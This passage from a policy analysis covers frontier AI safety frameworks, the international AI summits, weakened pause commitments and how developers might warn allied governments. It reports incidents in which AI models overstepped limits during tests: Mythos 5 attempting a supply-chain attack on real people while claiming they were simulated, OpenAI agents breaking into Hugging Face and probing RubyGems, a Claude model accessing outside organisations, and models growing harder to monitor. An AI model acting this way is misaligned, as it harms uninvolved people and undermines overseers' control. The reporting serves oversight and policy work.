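The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. In September 2024, four months after Seoul, only four companies had published one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The February 2025 deadline seems to have helped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was only a draft, and the company released the final version in August, six months late.

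METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had the same 12 companies in December 2025. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing that qualified. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Eight of the 20 signatories broke the promise if IBM and Samsung count as failures, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same figure. None of the three Chinese signatories published, compared with nine of the 11 American ones. Mistral, the only French signatory, had not published by June 2026 either.

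The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded in February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies had failed the stricter test of doing everything they had promised by the deadline. Its announcement, in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Meta and xAI alongside Mistral. Meta had a framework, but the group judged that it lacked some of what the company had promised.

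### How assessors scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

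The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation has had decades to develop its safety practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. But they calculated that a company could reach 54% by copying its peers' best existing practice on each criterion, so inexperience does not explain the whole gap. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to be cautious about G42's third place.

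Some of the weakest parts of the frameworks are the ones that matter most to a foreign government trying to predict what a company will do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so a government might not be able to tell whether the company would pause. It was also often unclear who had the final say.

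The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds.

Outsiders seldom have the access to make such comparisons. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that external checks were limited and that no standard audit existed. In self-reports to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta said they had put most of their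 frameworks into practice.

In July 2026 the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Zhipu had no framework but received a D-, partly because it had signed commitments and had a safety team. Mistral received an F. These grades are not directly comparable with SaferAI's percentages, because the reviewers used their own judgement to weigh the evidence. Still, both groups rated Anthropic and OpenAI above the other American developers.

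The Seoul clause on sharing secrets requires little. In the institute's survey, OpenAI reported that it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. That does not break the Seoul promise, because OpenAI decides when sharing is appropriate. California law is stricter and gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice.

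### What became of the promise to stop

Anthropic has made the clearest change to its promise to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026.

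The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out two situations in which the company will delay, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other situations it would "strongly consider" pausing.

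"Highly capable" here means roughly that AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic says it may be close to the second, so it may soon have to apply the new rules. The rules do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies have such models and some of them are careless.

Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. The Seoul record gives this view some support. Eight signatories did not publish a proper framework, DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, and nobody was checking whether the signatories would stop.

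The objection is that Seoul was meant to solve this problem by having companies make the same promise at the same time, so that none of them would have to stop alone. If each company now waits for proof that the others will stop, the promise no longer restrains anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic has a narrower defence under the Seoul preamble, since it announced the change and gave its reasons. This defence holds only if the preamble lets a company revise the promise itself, and not just its methods for keeping it.

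The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

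A company may still pause training over safety risks, as OpenAI has since done. In August 2026, it had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capabilities, the level at which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development and not only at release. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

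This is close to what paragraph IV asks for, but the threshold was not the only cause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework as its models approached the critical thresholds. A foreign government therefore could not assume the same threshold would stop the next model.

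### How the commitments compare with the playbooks

Like the playbooks, the Seoul commitments contain nothing on chip export controls. A shared position would have been hard to reach. The signatories now include Nvidia, which loses customers because of the controls; Anthropic, which supports them; and three companies from China, the country the controls target.

The commitments also do no better than the playbooks on allied governments, because the playbooks rely on a company's home government and the commitments write that reliance into a definition. The "trusted actors" clause would let a company follow Karnofsky's advice and share information with any cautious actor, but the commitments do not require this.

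The Seoul commitments go further on China than the playbooks in one respect, because Chinese companies signed them. Clymer wanted developers to agree in advance on what would make them all slow down. At Seoul, each company agreed to set its own trigger, and none agreed to stop because another had. They also didn't agree on any verification, which Greenblatt wanted AI companies to help develop. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, with conditions that the Seoul commitments lacked. Developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that each could verify.

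## What have developers done at the international AI summits?

Frontier developers took part in all four international AI summits between 2023 and 2026, and their joint pledges moved from safety testing to usage statistics. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The second was in Seoul. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026.

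### Bletchley Park

Britain called the first summit to work out the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed to a declaration on the risks and opportunities of AI.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), its statement as chair, lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. It also lists leaders from ten countries and the EU. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list.

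The participants agreed that new models need testing for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and that developers are responsible for running safety tests. Each government also agreed to ensure that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in its country. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their own models.

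Governments also planned to share test results with other countries where a developer would release the model, if they could do so safely. This is probably the closest any summit came to a system for informing allied governments. If US testers found that an American model could help attackers break into power grids, they could warn Britain or Japan before the model was released there. The weakness is that the warning has to go through the home government, which decides what is safe to share.

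Companies recognised the importance of working with governments on testing, but they did not specify which models they would hand over, when, or with how much access. If a company had given British testers nothing, it would have been hard to show that it had broken its word. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describes the outcome as an agreement that states would test new models before deployment, which is a firmer commitment than the wording contains.

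Britain also used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. Singapore, the EU and the United States set up their own bodies, which Singh and colleagues attribute partly to a "Bletchley effect". These bodies gave developers technical staff to talk to if they wanted to explain a dangerous result to a foreign government.

### Paris

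France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda. The companies that had signed at Seoul were due to publish their safety frameworks before it opened. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, one purpose of the summit series was to give leading companies a place to present and improve those frameworks. The statement governments agreed in Paris was mostly about sustainability, human rights and inclusion.

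Singh and colleagues count 58 countries that endorsed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the statement was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, argued in his speech that governments should talk more about AI's opportunities and that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation.

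Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement Anthropic published afterwards. He complained that the discussions were too slow and too vague for a technology that might amount to a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027. He did not criticise either government for refusing to sign.

Amodei wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda. The first was how democracies could stay ahead in AI, including by governing the supply chain for chips. The second was security, where he asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems acting on their own, with outside evaluators taking part. The third was economic disruption AI might cause, which he wanted governments to monitor.

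A company rarely asks governments to enforce its own voluntary promises. Amodei's proposals suited Anthropic, though that doesn't make him wrong. Enforcement would have fallen mainly on companies that had published no safety framework, and Anthropic had published its own in September 2023, well before the deadline. Tighter control of the chip supply would also have hurt its Chinese rivals.

Other critics agreed with him that the summit paid too little attention to severe risks. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that Paris was supposed to build on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul but had ignored them. It contrasted the proceedings with a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that the Future of Life Institute had urged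 countries not to sign the statement because it was so vague.

Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also called the event a missed opportunity in *The Paris AI Summit*, but they welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. They disagree with Amodei about which harms a summit should focus on. If transformative AI is a few years away, Amodei has the better case, because governments have few other occasions to discuss severe risks with the companies creating them.

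### New Delhi

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind went to New Delhi, where they posed for a photograph with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, according to TIME. One attendee quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said that few Chinese participants came.

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of them. Seven are North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, are Indian. The 11 named do not include any Chinese company, or Mistral and xAI, which had both signed at Seoul.

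The companies made two voluntary pledges, neither of which concerns severe risks. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The deadline is the next summit, according to The Asia Group. The second is to work with governments and local groups on better tests of how well AI performs in different languages and cultures. Companies remain free to choose the tools and methods, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

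Testing in more languages could help with safety by showing, for example, whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English also refuses in Hindi. But the pledge is about how useful AI is to more people, and a company could keep it without running such a test.

The pledges required little new work from some signatories. Anthropic had released its Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use its models for, in the week of the Paris summit a year earlier. It also announced in New Delhi that it was developing locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations. The company pledges covered only the economic subject among the three that Amodei had wanted on the agenda.

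Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, still consider the language pledge a large step forward, because existing tests cover most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages badly or not at all. They worry that companies will do only the minimum to meet it, for instance by translating an English health test into an Indian language, which might miss the questions that Indian patients ask about tuberculosis. They want independent evaluators and published results, which the pledge does not guarantee.

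Governments signed a separate declaration. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counted 88 signatories, including countries and organisations, shortly after the summit, and Singh and colleagues counted 94 by April. This time both the United States and Britain signed, as did China and Russia. The declaration does not contain the word "safety" and is not binding. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) pointed out that the summit created no means of enforcement.

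Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, warned against the dependence this could create. He argued that governments and hospitals need to be able to turn their AI on and off themselves, and should not rely on a supplier who might withdraw it. Mistral sells itself as the alternative to such suppliers, so his warning was partly a sales pitch. It looked more prescient four months later, when Anthropic switched off two models worldwide to comply with a US order.

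Developers also came to New Delhi to do business. Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that India had become its second-largest market and that its revenue there had doubled since October 2025. The company also opened an office in Bengaluru. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI became the first customer of a new data-centre business owned by the Indian company TCS. India's technology minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years.

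Some of the policymakers Nolan spoke to thought the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors more urgently than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was more hopeful. He thought it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments, and wanted those commitments to lead to binding agreements between governments.

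### The G7 and other standing processes

The chief executives met governments more directly in June 2026, when France invited them to a working lunch at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sat with the heads of government, as did executives from Meta, Mistral, Cohere and several smaller companies. The G7 had held a formal session with business leaders only once before, with internet executives in 2011, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026).

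Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all argued for cooperation among democracies. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States, and that Altman wanted an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. Altman also told the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to AI companies like his. According to an anonymous source cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei proposed cooperation on access to frontier models, on countering cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on chip trade that would exclude China.

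These proposals are for a group of democracies. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described Altman's forum to reporters as a place for democratic countries to work on safety standards under US leadership, though the proposal itself sounds open to all nations. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) quotes him as saying that standards could help those countries keep their access to frontier models. Access was a pressing issue because the US government had restricted foreign use of Anthropic's newest models five days before the lunch. By these accounts, none of the three executives proposed including China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration.

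Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, said afterwards that AI safety should not be left to technology companies, WGAU reported. Nobody made a binding commitment. In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

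Developers deal with the G7 more routinely through the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the code. The New Delhi signatories are expected to report their progress through the same framework, which was designed for managing the risks of advanced AI but would then also cover language tests. The Next Web judged that the G7's work on AI had so far produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable regulation.

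The International AI Safety Report also grew out of Bletchley. Independent experts write it, and developers are mainly its subject and its readers. At Paris, Amodei supported his second demand by citing the finding of nearly 100 experts that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or a loss of control. When a company wants foreign governments to take a risk seriously, such a report is more convincing than the company's own research because the experts have no product to sell.

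The United Nations has its own process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN resolution that established it scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations*. DFRLab hoped that the dialogue and the UN's new scientific panel would produce safety benchmarks and measurable indicators, which the New Delhi declaration lacks. Such benchmarks and indicators would affect developers mainly if national regulators adopted them.

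### Did the summits change what developers do?

Supporters of the summits can say that the meetings gave developers shared norms and contacts in foreign governments. The record on norms is mixed. METR notes that companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, so the practice slightly predates the summits. Eight signatories missed the Seoul deadline, but it probably led more companies to publish, particularly ones such as Naver and G42 that had been under less pressure from safety researchers.

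The norm set at Bletchley on outside testing has had less effect, since external checks on developers were still limited in 2026. Governments at Bletchley also planned to develop shared testing standards in due course. Two and a half years later, Altman and Hassabis were asking the G7 for a body to write them, which suggests that governments had made little progress.

Developers' contacts with government AI institutes have lasted better. The British and American institutes both survived a change of government and a change of name. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" days after the Paris summit, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Singh and colleagues find that such institutes now concentrate on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats. People at Bletchley worried about these risks too, so a developer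 with alarming test results can still take them to one of the institutes.

Sceptics think the summits gave companies publicity without imposing obligations on them, and drifted from safety to trade. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four main declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six at Paris and none at New Delhi. Counting words is a crude measure, as the renamed institutes show, and the companies' pledges are better evidence. Developers discussed government testing at Bletchley, promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not contain, and offered usage data and language tests at New Delhi.

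One defence of this change is that it brought more countries in. Ten countries endorsed the Seoul declaration and 92 endorsed the one at New Delhi. Many of the newcomers will buy AI rather than build it, and their governments have good reason to care whether it works in their languages and how it affects jobs. But a summit can discuss those subjects without dropping severe risks. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which referred to safety 15 times.

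The sceptics are right that the summits have moved away from severe risks, and developers share some of the responsibility. Amodei publicly asked for those risks to be at the top of the next summit's agenda, and a year later Anthropic signed pledges that left them out. Companies do not write the agenda, and it would have been odd for Anthropic to snub the government of its second-largest market by refusing to sign. But the signatories could have added a safety promise of their own.

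Every company pledge at the summits has been voluntary, so those made in New Delhi were no less binding than earlier ones. The pledges differ more in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, as promised at Seoul, but nobody could say whether it had done enough to recognise the importance of testing. The pledge on usage data is better designed in this respect than the Bletchley statement, though it matters less for safety.

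That pledge is due at the fifth summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. When the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the summit, he said it would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The official plan in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) is more general. It gives equal weight to prosperity and to "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", and invites businesses to preparatory events.

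The Global Network Initiative, a group that works on human rights in the technology industry, wants summit organisers to check progress on earlier pledges as well as announce new ones. In Geneva, the organisers could start by asking Mistral and Zhipu about the safety frameworks both companies promised at Seoul.

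## Should a developer inform allied governments, and through which channels?

No pledge made at the summits requires a developer to warn an ally about a dangerous model, but a developer should usually do so anyway, early enough for the ally to prepare. It can give this warning without sharing everything it knows. A warning that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial software is much less sensitive than the method of attack, which is less sensitive than the model weights. The objections to informing allies are fairly weak when the developer shares only a warning, though they are strong when it shares weights.

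### The case for telling allies

Allied governments have their own power grids, hospitals and banks to defend. Operators in different countries often run the same software, so a flaw that a model finds in the controls of an American water plant may also exist in a Japanese one. Each operator has to install its own repair and can't start until somebody tells it about the flaw.

AI incidents have already crossed borders. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

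Allies also control parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few allied governments can therefore affect how much compute everyone has, including the US developer, and they will use that power better if they understand what the chips make possible. This is a good reason to keep allies informed about the general pace of progress, but a weaker reason to brief them on a particular model, because a government can set chip policy without those details.

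Foreign testers may catch problems that a developer misses, because the developer's own staff work to a release deadline and share assumptions about what the model is likely to do. An outside institute can try different tests, and if it has access to several companies' models, it can find out whether a fault in one also appears in the others.

The remaining argument for informing allies is that they could act as a check on the home government. A model that can attack infrastructure is a potential weapon for the government that controls it. If only that government and the developer know about the model, other governments cannot question how it is used or recognise its activity in their own networks. Belfield makes a related case for the US and its allies building frontier AI jointly, which he thinks could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a purely national project. A briefing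 is a much weaker check than joint ownership, because an ally such as Japan could protest about a model's use but could not switch the model off.

### The case against, and some replies

Each additional recipient is another place from which secrets can leak. A foreign institute could leak them through its staff, its computers or the politicians it answers to. But an allied intelligence agency may keep a secret better than the developer does. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A developer can also let foreign testers use a model on the developer's machines instead of sending them the weights, although Belfield notes that thorough tests might require the weights.

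The law in a developer's home country can forbid sharing with allied governments altogether. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, and a developer that defied such an order to help an ally would take a large legal risk. Where such an order applies, that risk is a decisive reason not to share. Elsewhere, the possibility of legal limits is a reason for the developer to settle in advance what it may say.

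A warning may also cause the alarm that Karnofsky worried about and speed up the race it was meant to make safer. This risk is greatest with governments that could act quickly. The EU has little compute of its own, so alarmed EU officials might give Mistral more money, but that would not let Mistral overtake OpenAI within months. But staying silent does not reliably prevent alarm. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, and the European Commission was soon answering journalists' questions about it.

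The hardest objection is that alliances are a poor guide to who needs help. If a developer warns Britain and Japan but not Kenya, Kenyan hospitals remain open to the same attack. Governments left out may also conclude that they need their own models. A developer can reduce the unfairness by publishing repairs for everyone as soon as they exist, but it cannot remove it, because warning every government before the repairs are ready would probably alert some attackers too. Choosing recipients by who runs the vulnerable systems would be fairer than choosing by treaty, though the home government would probably be harder to persuade.

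### Britain tests models by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models before and after release, but only with the developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding with the British government in 2025. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, describes AISI's early access as a form of patronage. That access depends on the goodwill of American companies and, British officials now suspect, of the US government.

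A good example of such a test is AISI's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which already had users. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

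In one of AISI's tests, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with something the victims rely on, such as a piece of software. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. To find out why the model did this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for AISI's own study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

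The researchers found similar behaviour in other developers' models, though it was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. A company that tests only its own models cannot easily make that comparison, so this is some of the best evidence that foreign testers are useful. The incident also supports caution, because AISI's own set-up gave the model a route to its victims, so an ally's test caused some of the harm that such tests are meant to prevent. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

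AISI published its first report on the incident on 4 August. Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release, and that similar US organisations did get access (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). Later that month, Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

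In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still drew on pre-deployment tests, which indicated that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. But the British government cannot plan its defences around pre-deployment access that a developer can withhold for any new model, particularly if the US government can end it.

### The European Union has a right to reports

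The EU relies on its AI Act instead of invitations. A company may comply with the Act without following the Code of Practice, but according to the AI Futures blog, European officials would probably scrutinize any company that did so. By late 2025, every leading American developer except Meta had said it would follow the Code, although xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Well before release, a developer writes a framework that covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and weapons of mass destruction. For each, it has to describe in detail how its models could cause harm. It also sends the AI Office forecasts of future risk, which must include numbers and reasons. Before each release, qualified independent evaluators have to test the model.

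The report that the AI Office receives within three weeks of release includes test results on what the model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it schemes or deliberately underperforms in tests. The developer also supplies the document that describes how the model should behave and the standing instructions it runs under.

The developer has to tell the AI Office which attackers its security is meant to stop and why its measures are good enough. The minimum security level is roughly SL3, which would not stop state hackers. The developer must also guard against sabotage by the model and against the model copying itself out of the company's control.

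The three-week delay sensibly gives safety staff time to write the report. The AI Futures Project argues that if it were due on release day, a company in a hurry would push them into writing something hasty and uninformative. But the delay is a risk for a grid operator, because officials in Brussels may read about a dangerous ability after attackers have begun to use it. They may not read about it at all, because developers can withhold parts of a report if national security law requires it. Details of how an American model attacks infrastructure are an obvious candidate for withholding.

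The EU AI Act has a separate procedure for serious incidents, which developers must report to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as serious. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have criticised the terms as vague. According to the AI Futures blog, the Code also expects reports when a hacker steals a model or a model escapes from its developer. All these cases involve something that has already gone wrong, so a developer that discovers its model could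 black out a city has no incident to report.

OpenAI seems to have read the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents narrowly. It told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face but did not report the German-language website. It filed no formal report on RubyGems, where outside researchers say its agents looked for a way to exploit a new security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act did require a report on Hugging Face but might not cover future incidents.

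### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, and imposing fines and market bans. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Developers of the riskiest models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

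The AI Office also opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers. The tool could matter a good deal for internal models, because an employee may be the only person willing to tell a foreign government about one. But the AI Futures Project had pointed out that the Act gives AI company employees no new protection if they speak up.

The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic began with the Hugging Face break-in and a similar escape at Anthropic, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked about outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out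 of.

By late November the Commission was asking for more information, according to Uuk's newsletter. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem that AISI described a week later.

No formal proceedings had opened by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

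Any case will probably depend on the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Some lawyers think it does not, because both companies were testing their models when the escapes happened. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments for months without having any obligations to the EU under the Act.

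The Commission also has to trust much of what developers tell it. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the ability to check those declarations, for instance on compute use and test results. AISI has experience of testing models itself but no legal right to access them, so it and the Commission would both gain from working together.

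### Japan, South Korea, Australia and other allies

Several other allies have institutes that could receive a warning. Belfield lists Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Singapore among the members of the international network, alongside the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. Members can consult one another, but membership does not entitle them to examine a company's model.

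Agreements with individual developers fill part of the gap. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, which gives the two sides a reason to talk regularly. Like Britain's arrangements, the memorandum depends on the company's willingness to cooperate. In July 2025, only the EU and China required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

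A developer could brief the whole network at once, which would save time and treat its members equally. But information shared with 11 members is more likely to leak than information shared with a single institute, so this channel suits warnings about a type of attack better than details of how a model carries it out.

### Will European leverage last?

The AI Futures Project doubts that Europe's legal rights will matter much at a critical moment. It expects the best models to become too costly to offer to the public, so the AI Office would receive fewer reports and developers would have less reason to fear fines. A company might then refuse to pay a fine, claim that national security exempts it, or leave the EU.

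The project expects some of the Code's benefits to survive even then. A company would have no reason to throw away its threat models or dismantle its security, and the documents it had prepared for the EU would be ready if the US government asked for them in an emergency.

Some events in 2026 fit this forecast. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, so at least one leading model never went on general sale. The June order cut Europeans off more abruptly, but it was a government decision, which the argument about cost does not cover. Europe could therefore lose the strongest models while they are still profitable to sell, sooner than the AI Futures Project expected.

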